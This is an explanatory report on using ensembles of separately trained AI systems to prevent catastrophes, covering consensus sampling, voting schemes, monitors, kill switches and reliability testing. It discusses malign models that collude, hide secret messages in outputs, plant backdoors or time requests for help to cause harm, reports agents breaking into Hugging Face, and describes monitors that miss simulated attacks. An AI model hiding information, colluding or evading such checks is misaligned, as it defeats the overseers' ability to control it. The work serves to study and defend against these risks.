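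The requirement that no malign model ever predicts better than the benign one is even harder to meet. Demski imagines a system that learns to imitate a woman called Sally, whose many small preferences can't be deduced from one another. A benign model happens to be right about Sally's taste in flowers, and a malign one about her taste in butter. If butter unexpectedly becomes important to Sally, the benign model falls down the ranking and may drop off the list. Once bad luck of this kind has removed every benign model, the malign ones can agree on a catastrophe. By Demski's deliberately low estimate, the list would need at least 10¹⁰⁰ entries to include an exact model of a person from the start.

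Cohen answers that each lucky guess should have a benign version and a malign version, so the balance between them stays roughly the same. But he grants that a practical method of generating models might miss the benign version. This concession matters a lot for trained systems, because a set of three judges, or even 100, cannot include a benign version of every lucky malign one. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also acknowledge that an exact model of the demonstrator will often be unattainable, and that the model will always differ somewhat from the person.

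Demski thinks the real deal-breaker is that any malign model can control when the system asks for help. In a self-driving car, a malign model could trigger a request just as the car needs to swerve. Cohen replied that the learner imitates what the driver would do when suddenly called on, so if the driver would react badly, all the accurate models predict the bad reaction, and the car crashes whether or not the system asks for help. Demski objected that the driver would then have to stay as alert the whole time as if they were driving. Cohen proposed warning the driver a few seconds before any likely request, or having a small team in simulators stand by for many cars.

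These measures would help, but the objection also exposes a weakness in the proof. A driver who has been drinking coffee for an hour acts differently from one who has been steering, so the setting is no longer fair in the sense the theorem requires. Kosoy's sketch likewise assumes that asking for help can never make safe behaviour unsafe, which Kosoy says people should question.

Cohen also argued that a malign model can misuse its power to request help only once, because the learner then discards it for making a false prediction. Choosing one moment out of a million to make the request conveys about 20 bits of information, which Cohen thinks is too little to be dangerous. Demski assumes that a sufficiently intelligent model could exploit any channel to the outside world.

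Cohen's reply is much weaker for the grid company than for the imitator, because the company's benign judges make mistakes too. If each judge wrongly refuses 1% of good commands, it will refuse about ten of the 1,000 it sees each day. A company that discarded a judge after one wrong refusal would probably have none left by the end of the first day. If it keeps them, a malign judge can refuse ten good commands of its choice every day without standing out. The judge could convey about 78 bits a day through its choice of commands, but the refusals themselves are the greater danger, because it could behave well on routine work and save them for emergencies. Any command whose refusal could cause a disaster should therefore not require unanimous approval.

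Even benign systems could stop at a bad time. Christiano asked whether all the well-behaved systems in the world might block action at once. If many grid operators used the same judges, one huge storm could create unfamiliar conditions on all their grids and stop their agents within minutes, when the engineers who would have to take over were already busiest.

Demski's remaining objection is that a developer can't keep the system in a safe training environment until it has learned everything it needs and stops asking questions. If the models are computer programs up to a given length, the best guarantee on how long the learning takes grows with that length faster than any function a computer could calculate. Cohen and colleagues' theorem also allows the questions to continue for a long time. For example, it is compatible with a probability of asking that falls as t⁻⁰·³⁴, where t is the number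 of decisions so far. After a million decisions, that learner would have asked about 14,000 questions and would still be asking about once every 110 decisions.

Cohen considers the need for human help a small burden, since one person can answer questions for many copies of the system. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), which reuses the imitator to restrain a reward-seeking agent, however, concedes that the continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback. For the grid company, one question per 110 decisions would mean about nine questions a day, which is manageable if they can wait.

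Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) address the slow learning in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. They confirm that a learner's confidence that nothing will ever go wrong can grow more slowly than any computable function. Its confidence about the near future typically becomes high much sooner, and their agent relies on that. The agent always receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its designers make it believe that a huge loss is possible. It learns that the loss is unlikely in familiar situations, but it can't rule the loss out in new ones. The value it expects then falls, and a trusted mentor takes over if that value drops below a fixed threshold.

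Ebtekar and Cohen prove that this agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, while the mentors step in less and less often. They also prove that the agent's own choices never cause certain simple kinds of unprecedented event before a mentor has caused one. The mentors only have to know a safe action, not recognise every catastrophe. As with the imitator, the theory is far from practice, because no computer can run the ideal agent exactly.

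### What developers do

As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have reported using disagreement between separately trained systems to stop catastrophic behaviour. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes developers' emergency measures, which work differently. At OpenAI, one AI reads the written reasoning of others and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company wants to fully automate shutdown in severe cases. It reports that the current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

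Anthropic also uses AI to monitor AI, and can flag suspicious behaviour, delay risky actions and alert people. It tested its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight attacks every time, caught 12 only some of the time, and missed 20 every time. Running the same monitor repeatedly could therefore help with the 12 but would probably do little about the 20. A separately trained monitor might catch some of the 20 if it had different blind spots.

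MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, already sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that lets an operator stop a single request, one agent or a whole company's account by blocking the credentials the agents need. Instead of an operator, a rule could trigger such a switch whenever the systems disagree. The decision to stop would then not depend on one monitor's judgement, but at least one system would still have to detect the danger.

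## Reaching agreement when many answers are acceptable

The grid company's judges only have to approve or refuse a command, so two judges that are both right always agree. But many tasks have no single right answer. After a blackout, the company might want an AI system to write a plan for restoring power, and thousands of plans might work. Three sound systems would probably write three different plans, so if the company acted only on matching plans, it would almost never act.

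Christiano illustrates the difficulty with an AI system that picks at random from 100 answers to a question, 99 of them good and one bad. Nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the good ones, and copies that pick different good answers have no way to agree on one. No rule for combining the copies can then bring the chance of a bad answer below 1%. Waiting until two copies give the same answer doesn't help, because they are as likely to match on the bad answer as on any particular good one, so 1% of matches would be bad.

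### Deliberation and voting

In the 2016 arrangement that Christiano calls reliability amplification, three agents from one training process confer, propose actions and vote. Each agent can approve any number of proposals, and the proposal with the most approvals wins, with ties broken at random.

Let ε be the chance that a given agent is malign. Picking one of the three proposals at random would fail with probability ε, the same as using a single agent. But if two benign agents can always outvote a malign one, the arrangement fails only when at least two agents are malign. The probability of that is about 3ε², the same as under majority rule.

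Christiano regards a fall in risk from ε to the order of ε² as the best case, because it requires the benign agents to recognise good and bad proposals reliably. Suppose a lone malign agent's proposal still wins one time in ten. For ε = 1%, the arrangement then fails about 0.3% of the time. This is only a roughly threefold improvement over one agent, and it stays about the same however small ε is.

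*Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) reports that Everaere and colleagues extended Condorcet's jury theorem from majority voting to approval voting. Under the extended theorem, adding voters makes the correct option more likely to win if voters are more likely to approve it than any incorrect option. This condition fails if a malign agent can write a proposal that benign agents find more convincing than any good one, and adding voters then makes the bad proposal more likely to win.

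The agents must also be roughly equal in ability. Two people deliberating with a malicious superintelligence would probably end up doing what it wanted. Even if they always rejected its own proposal, it could vote for whichever of their two proposals contained a mistake too subtle for them to notice. The chance that at least one of three agents is malign is about 3ε, so a malign agent could influence the outcome about three times as often as if there were only one agent.

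Plans with many steps raise another problem. Suppose each agent has its own scheme for restoring the grid, and the vote selects the first step of agent A's scheme. Only A knows how the scheme continues, so the company depends on A alone, and the other two can't take over if A fails. Christiano proposes that the agents work out a shared plan that any of them could carry on. Writing such a plan and criticising one another's proposals leaves each agent less time to think about the task itself.

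Christiano wanted this method for a larger scheme, in which a developer repeatedly builds a stronger agent out of many calls to a weaker one. If the stronger agent makes ten calls and any malign one can ruin the result, each round multiplies the failure probability by about ten. A vote among three could then reduce it again. Starting from 0.1%, a round of building raises the failure probability to about 1%, and an ideal vote cuts it to about 0.03%. Starting from 1%, the same two steps raise it to about 2.6%, so the scheme works only if the agents are reliable to begin with.

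These calculations treat the three agents as independent draws, each either benign on every input or malign. A reader pointed out that voting backfires on inputs that would make almost any agent fail, as it does in Eckhardt and Lee's model. Christiano treated such inputs as a separate problem. The proposed remedy was to break each input into pieces so small that no agent saw a harmful phrase or argument whole, but Christiano later added that this can't work on its own.

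### Comparing probabilities instead of answers

A generative model assigns a probability to every possible output, and software can compute that probability even for an output that another model wrote. For a language model, it multiplies the probabilities of the successive tokens (words or parts of words). Kalai and colleagues use these probabilities so that models don't have to give identical answers to agree. If two models independently wrote the same long plan, that would be good evidence that the plan was not a trick peculiar to one of them. This almost never happens, but it is nearly as reassuring if one model writes a plan that the other would have written with about the same probability.

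The idea comes from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023), which aims to stop a model from reproducing protected works in its training data. The method splits the data into two parts so that each work appears in only one, trains a model on each part, and favours outputs to which both models assign high probability. A model that has never seen a poem is extremely unlikely to reproduce it. Vyas and colleagues measure protection in bits. With k bits, the combined model is at most 2ᵏ times as likely to reproduce the poem as a model that never had access to it.

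Kalai and colleagues extended this approach to models that may be actively harmful, and named their method consensus sampling. The designer supplies k models, a number s of them to rely on as safe (without saying which), and a maximum number of rounds, R. Each round works as follows:

1. Choose one of the k models at random and have it write an output.
2. Look up the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
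3. Divide the average of the s smallest probabilities by the average of all k. Return the output with a probability equal to this ratio.
4. If the output is not returned, start another round. After R unsuccessful rounds, abstain.

Suppose there are only three possible outputs: two good plans, a and b, and an unsafe plan, u. Two safe models divide their probability between a and b, while an unsafe model always writes u. With s = 2, the calculation looks like this:

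| Output | Safe model 1 | Safe model 2 | Unsafe model | Average of two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 68% |
| b | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 67% |
| u | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0% |

A round returns a with probability 0.37 × 0.68 = 0.25, the chance of drawing it times the chance of accepting it, and returns b with probability 0.20. A round therefore returns a plan 45% of the time, and the algorithm abstains with probability 55% if R = 1 and about 5% (0.55⁵) if R = 5. It never returns u, whereas using the output of a randomly chosen model would return u a third of the time.

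With s = 3, the ratio is always 1, so the algorithm accepts the first output it draws, even if that output is u. With s = 1, the algorithm uses only the smallest probability, so the unsafe model can block both good plans by giving them zero probability. With s = 2, one unsafe model cannot get its own plan accepted or block the other models' plans.

The method will sometimes reject an excellent answer that only one model could have produced. Kalai and colleagues accept this because that model might also be the malicious one. They compare such an answer to Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the US standards agency NIST approved. It looked like the most elegant design available, but the National Security Agency had planted a back door in it.

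### The bound and its proof

A model's risk is its chance of writing an unsafe output. The main theorem is that, for any prompt and any set of unsafe outputs, the risk of consensus sampling is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

The proof starts with the chance that one round returns a particular output. This is the chance of drawing the output, multiplied by the ratio in step 3. The chance of drawing it is the average of all k probabilities, which cancels with the same term in the ratio and leaves the average of the s smallest. Over R rounds, the chance of returning the output is at most R times that average. For each output, the average of the s smallest probabilities is no more than the average of the probabilities from the s safest models. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs shows that the total risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models.

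If the two safe models in the example each give u a probability of one in a million, the theorem limits the risk over five rounds to five in a million. The exact risk is about 2.1 in a million. The unsafe model's certainty about u has almost no effect, but the ensemble is about twice as risky as either safe model alone.

How often the algorithm abstains depends on overlap, which is how much probability the models place on the same outputs. The overlap of the two safe models is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. In the example, this is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. When two of three models are safe, each round succeeds with a probability of at least half the overlap, here 0.45. If the overlap were 0.2, a round might succeed only 10% of the time, and the designer would have to allow 44 rounds to keep the chance of abstaining below 1%.

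However many rounds R are allowed, the risk is never more than 1/Z times the average risk of the s safest models, where Z is the probability that each round succeeds. With an overlap of 0.2, the ensemble is therefore at most ten times as risky as the safe models. Kalai and colleagues also prove that any different method that abstains no more often has a higher worst-case multiple of the safe models' risk.

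A related result limits how much information an unsafe model can hide in the output. Consensus sampling behaves exactly as if the safe models wrote R outputs and the unsafe ones could only influence which of these to return, or whether to return any. With R = 5 there are six possibilities, so an output can carry at most about 2.6 bits from the unsafe models. This limit applies to each prompt separately, so it does not rule out leaking a 20-digit card number, which takes 67 bits, over 26 prompts.

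### Where independence comes in

The theorem assumes that at least s models have a very low risk on the prompt, an assumption that Kalai and colleagues concede is neither trivial nor inherently justified. It does not assume that models fail independently, so the unsafe models can be identical or coordinate with each other.

Independent training is one reason to believe the assumption. If each of three training runs has a 1% chance of producing a malign model, independently of the others, the chance that fewer than two models are benign is about 3 in 10,000. If all three runs share a doubtful training method, the chance could be several per cent, as in the earlier calculation. Vyas and colleagues could avoid this problem because a developer can put each copyrighted work in only one part of the data, but no developer knows how to confine a malign disposition to one model.

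When benign models share a mistake, consensus sampling doesn't multiply their individual risks into a smaller one. Suppose two models each write the same good plan 99.9% of the time and the same bad plan 0.1% of the time. If the company required their plans to match, the bad plan would get through once in a million attempts. Consensus sampling would accept whatever either model wrote, because both models give every plan the same probability, and would return the bad plan once in 1,000 attempts. A unanimity rule is much safer when there are only a few possible answers, as with the judges' verdicts. To meet a target of one catastrophe in ten billion decisions, consensus sampling with R = 5 would need safe models that fail no more than about once in 50 billion decisions.

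The method is more useful for harms that a benign model would practically never cause. Kalai and colleagues contrast these with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. If a prompt has a 5% chance of succeeding against a safe model, a bound ten times as high is nearly worthless. But the chance that an honest model encodes a particular 67-bit message is about one in 10²⁰, and ten times that is still negligible. The same reasoning applies to a back door that makes a model misbehave when its prompt contains a secret phrase. An attacker would have to plant it in more than k − s of the models.

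The guarantee also holds only if the reported probabilities are accurate. Suppose each safe model gives u a probability of one in a million, and the unsafe model always writes u but reports that same probability. The ratio in step 3 is then 1, so the algorithm accepts u whenever it draws the unsafe model. Software that runs the model can prevent this by sampling from the probabilities it records, but a company that rents a model over the internet has to trust the supplier to report them correctly.

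### A test with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues tried the method on Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images from text. They used 30 prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", and three sources of images. Two were ordinary runs of the model, and the third used the same model but hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in every image. The numbers were invisible, but decoding software recovered them from all 150 images that contained one.

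Choosing a source at random would have returned an image with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 returned no such image for any of the 30 prompts at any setting. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. With only 30 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the rate of unsafe images is 0% to 12%, so the experiment alone is very weak evidence of a low failure rate.

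The set-up was also easy, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge by calling it a sanity check. The unsafe source gave its own image a probability of 1 and every other image 0, so it stood out as much as possible. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. With complete overlap, the theory predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and about 6%, and the measured rates are close to these given the small sample. The experiment confirms that the algorithm works as designed on real image probabilities, but it couldn't show how often separately trained models would overlap.

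In another experiment, the unsafe source was harder to distinguish. It produced random 64-bit strings but fixed some of the bits to spell a secret. A one-bit secret appears in half of all random strings, so consensus sampling could not be expected to suppress it. Longer secrets were suppressed much more strongly. A 16-bit secret appears by chance once in 65,536 strings, and by the theorem five rounds would return it at most about once in 13,000 attempts.

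### Why long texts rarely overlap

Small differences in style can leave two good models with almost no overlap. Suppose two otherwise identical models use an optional comma 50% and 60% of the time. After ten such choices their overlap is about 74%. After 100 it is about 31%, and after 1,000 it is about one in 700. Real models differ in many more ways, and Vyas and colleagues found very little overlap between language models even when the training methods were identical.

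Kalai and colleagues suggest that the decline could be slower than this, because a good language model adapts to the text so far. If the first half of a plan uses a certain style of punctuation, both models will probably continue it, even if they would otherwise have used different styles. How much this helps would have to be measured.

*Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to estimate the overlap between two models, which is one minus their total variation distance. If the models' exact next-token probabilities are available, the number of queries needed is proportional to n/ε², where n is the length of the text in tokens and ε is here the acceptable error. For 1,000 tokens and an error of 0.01, that is on the order of ten million queries. An error of this size is small enough to distinguish an overlap of 50% from one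 of 40%, but too large to distinguish an overlap of one in a million from zero.

Price and colleagues also found that the probabilities can be unreliable. Two software systems that run identical model weights can produce meaningfully different outputs. The same request can get slightly different probabilities depending on which other requests the computer processes at the same time. Repeating a query and averaging the answers removes much of this noise but takes more computation.

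When overlap is tiny, consensus sampling remains safe but is nearly useless. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is one in a million, the designer might have to allow about nine million rounds to reduce abstention to 1%. The resulting risk could be up to two million times that of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues mention a shortcut that multiplies the chance of acceptance by 2ᴸ, capped at 1, but it loosens the bound on risk by the same factor, which is about a thousand when L = 10.

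A better solution is to give the models less freedom in how they express an answer. For instance, the answers of separately trained models may overlap substantially when the models are asked for a chemical formula. The grid company could ask for a plan written as numbered switching operations from a standard list. This would remove differences of style, though the order of the steps could still vary.

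Kalai and colleagues also suggest having a small model, too weak to hide anything harmful, write the final answer. Several powerful models could each give it short hints and then check whether its answer is valid. The answers would be similar because they all came from the same small model. Nobody has yet shown that this preserves the powerful models' abilities, and a malign model might do harm through its hints.

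*Strong Copyright Protection for Language Models via Adaptive Model Fusion* (2024) describes a more practical method, CP-Fuse, which combines two models at every token instead of comparing finished texts. It keeps the text so far about equally likely under both models, which prevents the output from following a passage that only one of them has memorised. In the paper's examples, its text was good and contained substantially less memorised material than text from Vyas and colleagues' method. A similar method might work for safety, but a malign model, unlike a memorised passage, could adapt its probabilities to the text as it develops.

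### Doing without abstention

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a variant that always returns an answer. It runs the same R rounds and records the rejected outputs. If every round fails, it takes the rejected outputs that had the highest chances of acceptance, up to s of them. For each one, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities the models gave it, and returns the output with the highest total.

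This removes an important protection. In the example with plans a, b and u, a single round of the new method returns whichever plan it draws, either by accepting it or by falling back on it, so it returns the unsafe plan, u, a third of the time. With five rounds, it returns u about 1.7% of the time if it counts repeated drafts separately. Ordinary consensus sampling would abstain 5% of the time and never return u.

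The paper's proof adds a term to the bound on risk, equal to the probability that every round fails times the probability that the fallback answer is unsafe. The proof treats this term as negligible because the probability that every round fails shrinks as the number of rounds, R, grows. But when the overlap is small, R must be very large to make that probability negligible. In the paper's own experiments, ordinary consensus sampling abstained between 72% and 83% of the time on average. The new method would reach its fallback stage about that often at the same settings, so the extra term would be far from negligible.

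The experiments simulated groups of safe and unsafe models, using probabilities from small Qwen models on harmful requests. The "safe rate" is the share of all attempts that returned an answer written by a safe model. When unsafe models were in the minority, the safe rate was 83% for the new method and 20% for ordinary consensus sampling. When the unsafe models colluded, for example by giving good answers very low probabilities, the rates were 68% and 1%, respectively.

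Those figures make the new method look much safer than it is, because the safe rate counts an abstention as a failure. Without collusion, the new method returned an answer from an unsafe model in about 17% of attempts, compared with about 8% for ordinary consensus sampling. With collusion, the figures were about 32% and 16%. When the new method did answer, a larger share of its answers came from safe models, so it may suit a chatbot that has to reply. For the grid company, a bad plan could be catastrophic and an abstention only means calling an engineer, so ordinary consensus sampling is the better choice.

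*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* also describes a way to learn from answers that later prove unsafe. The system finds the model that gave such an answer the highest probability and excludes that model from similar tasks. In the simulations, about 90% of the models identified this way were unsafe. Like the consensus algorithm, this method can remove a model only after its behaviour shows that it is unsafe, which may be too late if the first mistake is a catastrophe.

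Reliable Consensus Sampling assumes that more than half of the models are safe. The others may behave in any way, and a single attacker may control all of them. As with the original, the argument that most of the models are safe has to rest on how they were trained, and correlated training would weaken it.

### Many checkers for one answer

The repeated checking that Watts and Sokol tested avoids the problem of many good answers more simply. The checkers, all copies of one model, vote on a finished answer. They have to agree on a verdict rather than on the wording of a plan, so it doesn't matter if many other plans would have been just as good.

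This can get below the 1% floor in Christiano's example if the checkers can tell good answers from bad ones at least some of the time. Suppose a checker approves each of the 99 good answers 70% of the time and the bad one 20% of the time, and five checkers must all approve. A good answer passes 17% of the time and the bad one 0.03% of the time, so about one accepted answer in 52,000 is bad. The company has to generate and check about six answers for every one it accepts.

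Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as the company spends more on checking, if the answer most likely to win a checker's approval is a safe one. This condition resembles the one for approval voting. Good answers don't have to be more common than bad ones, and the checkers don't have to be especially accurate. But they acknowledge that nobody can guarantee that the condition holds when the number of possible answers is extremely large.

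If checkers are more likely to approve a bad plan than an ordinary good one, adding checkers makes the system more dangerous. Suppose each checker approves ordinary good plans 73% of the time but approves one particular bad plan 95% of the time, and the writer produces that bad plan once in 10,000 attempts. If ten checkers must all approve, about one accepted plan in 700 is the bad one. With 35 checkers, about half are. A small pilot would probably never include the bad plan, so extra checking would appear to make the system safer.

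The method assumes that copies of the checker vote independently once the answer is fixed. This is reasonable when the copies differ only in the random sampling of their words and none sees the others' votes. But rerunning one model can correct only slips in judgement, not a tendency to approve a certain kind of bad plan.

Requiring approval from several developers' models, as the grid company does with its judges, would reduce this weakness. It would still not catch a secret message or a software flaw that no checker can see. Consensus sampling might catch these, but only if the company could get the models to write overlapping plans.

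## Showing that the target has been met

Suppose the grid company must convince a regulator that its ensemble keeps the risk of a catastrophe over a million commands below 1 in 10,000. If every command could cause a catastrophe, the three judges can fail together on at most one command in 10 billion. If only one command in a thousand is dangerous, they can all approve at most one dangerous command in 10 million.

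### What a clean test record can show

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, an assessor can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. Showing that p is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. These bounds hold only if the trials come from the same mix of inputs as real use and somebody can recognise a failure.

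To support the figure of 1 in 10 billion, the company would need 30 billion clean commands, which is 82,000 years of its traffic. It would need 30 million dangerous commands to support the figure of 1 in 10 million. Real dangerous commands arrive about once a day, so collecting that many would also take 82,000 years.

Two papers from 1993 made this problem well known among engineers. One of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), considers a flight system that is allowed to fail with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a tester running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies the wait would be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets rarely allowed more than ten.

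AI systems are easier to copy than flight computers. If a judge takes ten seconds to reach a verdict, 10,000 copies could judge 30 billion test commands in about a year. Butler and Finelli also allowed an exception for systems that act rarely but run quickly in tests, which suits the grid company. They calculated that if a system handles one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the average wait for a failure at the 10⁻⁹ level is only 1.3 years.

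Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on two decades of the problem and observed that faster computers had made very long tests feasible. Confidence is then limited by how far the test equipment and the oracle (the means of deciding which answers are right) can be trusted. The grid company would have to generate its 30 million dangerous commands with a simulator, and an error in the simulator could make all of them unrepresentative.

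The other paper from 1993 puts the argument in terms of belief. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, imagined an assessor who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. For this assessor, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a million clean commands, the chance that the next million will also be clean is only one half. To be 99.99% sure that the next million will be clean, an assessor would need to have seen about 10 billion clean commands. Fewer would be enough only if the assessor started with a strong belief that the system is reliable, and that belief needs its own evidence.

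Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command-and-control system whose developers made a repair after each failure. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Repairs can also introduce new faults. If the company retrained a judge after a failure, it would have to restart its count of clean trials.

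A developer might appeal to its track record instead. If a method has succeeded all n times it has been tried, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Suppose a developer has trained 20 systems by one method and knows that all 20 are benign. The chance that the next is malign is then 1 in 22, or 4.5%, just inside the 4.6% that the company's target allows for each of its three systems. But the assessor is still unsure how good the method is, and that uncertainty applies to all three new systems at once. The chance that all three are malign is therefore about 1 in 2,000, roughly five times the result of cubing 4.5%. Meeting the target would take about 37 benign systems in a row. That would require a great deal of pretraining, and the developer would also need a way to establish that the systems are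 benign.

### Why an ensemble does not shorten the test

Testing each judge separately and multiplying the failure rates saves tests only by assuming that the judges fail independently, which is what needs to be shown. This is Butler and Finelli's main point about software with several versions. Showing that one judge approves fewer than one dangerous command in 1,000 takes only 3,000 tests without a failure, and three such judges would have a joint failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently. In general, the joint failure rate is the product of the separate rates plus a term for correlation. Short tests can measure the product, but the joint rate can't be below one in a billion unless the correlation term is too, and finding out whether it is takes as many tests as measuring the joint rate directly.

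In their example, each of three versions fails once in a million executions and runs once a second, and a majority vote decides the output. If the versions failed independently, the trio's failure probability would be about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without that assumption, they say, this probability could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred.

A long record without joint failures can make the mistaken assumption of independence more convincing. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. An assessor who took this as evidence of independence would claim a failure rate of 3 in 10 billion per hour, but the real rate would be more than 300 times as high. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's can show that independence fails for moderately reliable programs, but Butler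 and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could show that it holds for extremely reliable ones.

The company can still test the ensemble as a whole. If it shows three million dangerous commands to all three judges and they never all approve the same one, the joint failure rate is below one in a million with 95% confidence, however correlated the judges' failures are. An ensemble is more likely than a single judge to pass such a test, but passing is equally strong evidence of a low failure rate in either case.

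### A second channel that may be perfect

Multiplication is legitimate in one arrangement. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) analysed systems with two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England. Its main protection system had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and ran on about 100,000 lines of code, too many to claim they were free of faults. The backup was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults.

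Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails every time A does. The chance of a system failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
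3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about B, the same for every demand. For an assessor who already knows p_A, learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail on this demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, and

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

This calculation remains valid even if some demands are harder than others, because step 2 already assumes that an imperfect B fails on every demand that A fails on. For two ordinary channels, such differences in difficulty would invalidate the calculation.

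Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and doubts about them can be linked. If A fails a test because its designers misunderstood what the plant needed, B's designers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby account for such cases with a probability C that some shared mistake defeats both channels, which gives a bound of about C + p_A × p_B. With C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Reducing p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴ each would cut the product to 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of C.

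A related method avoids choosing a value for C. Littlewood and Rushby say assessors can "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If they are 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is too, they can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. This leaves a 15% chance that it fails more often, by an unknown amount. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect" in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*.

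A general-purpose language model could not serve as channel B. A claim of perfection needs a simple design, an exact statement of what the channel must never do, and preferably a proof that it never does it. A single failure in testing disproves the claim. Language models make mistakes routinely, so p_B would be 1 and the bound would be no better than p_A. A tiny neural network with a few numerical inputs might qualify, because software can sometimes check every case. The best candidate is an ordinary program, such as an interlock that uses a map of the circuits to work out how many customers a command would cut off, and blocks the command if there are too many. The AI judges would then be channel A. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) makes a similar proposal for a caregiving robot. One of its safety layers relies on a model of the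 robot's dynamics that shares no parameters with the language model, which makes it practical to estimate how often the two fail together.

The interlock could greatly reduce the number of tests the grid company needs, because a perfect interlock stays perfect however often the company uses it. Suppose the judges together approve at most one dangerous command in 10,000, which 30,000 clean tests could support. Over the 1,000 dangerous commands in a million, the chance that they let at least one through is at most about 9.5%. If the interlock has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect, the lifetime risk is at most about 1 in 10,500. Adding a C of 1 in 100,000 for shared mistakes raises it to about 1 in 9,500, very close to the target. Without the interlock, the company would need 30 million tests instead of 30,000.

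The argument already assumes that an imperfect interlock fails whenever the judges do, so it holds up fairly well even against a malign agent that looks for gaps in the interlock. The weak point is p_A, because malign judges could pass the tests and fail later. Even if the judges approved every dangerous command, the interlock alone would keep the lifetime risk to about 1 in 1,000.

The estimate of C is much harder to defend because it depends on whether the interlock's rule covers every kind of catastrophe. A limit on disconnected customers, for example, doesn't cover a command that damages a transformer. If there is a 1% chance that the rule leaves out one kind and that the judges also overlook it, then C is 1% and the other figures hardly matter.

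Littlewood and Rushby describe a near-accident of this kind. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers could control the pumps, and the one that the system rated healthier was in charge, but a fault prevented its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer discarded its signal unless both control computers had failed. The designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. Investigators recommended that the device should always be able to raise the alarm. For the same reason, the grid company's interlock should be able to block a command even when all three judges seem to be working.

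### Estimating behaviour too rare to sample

Testers can also reduce the number of tests by looking for failures where they are most likely. In importance sampling, a tester draws inputs from a distribution that makes failures more common, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for this. If one command in a million fools a judge, and the tester makes such commands 10,000 times as common, about one test in 100 will produce a failure.

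*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares methods for estimating how often a small language model would choose a particular next token. The tokens had true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, which Wu and Hilton measured by running the model on more than four billion random inputs. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling did best. Another method split the model's internal activity into two parts and recombined parts from different inputs, turning 65,536 real samples into four billion artificial ones. This works only if the two parts vary independently, which is the same kind of assumption needed to multiply the failure rates of separate judges.

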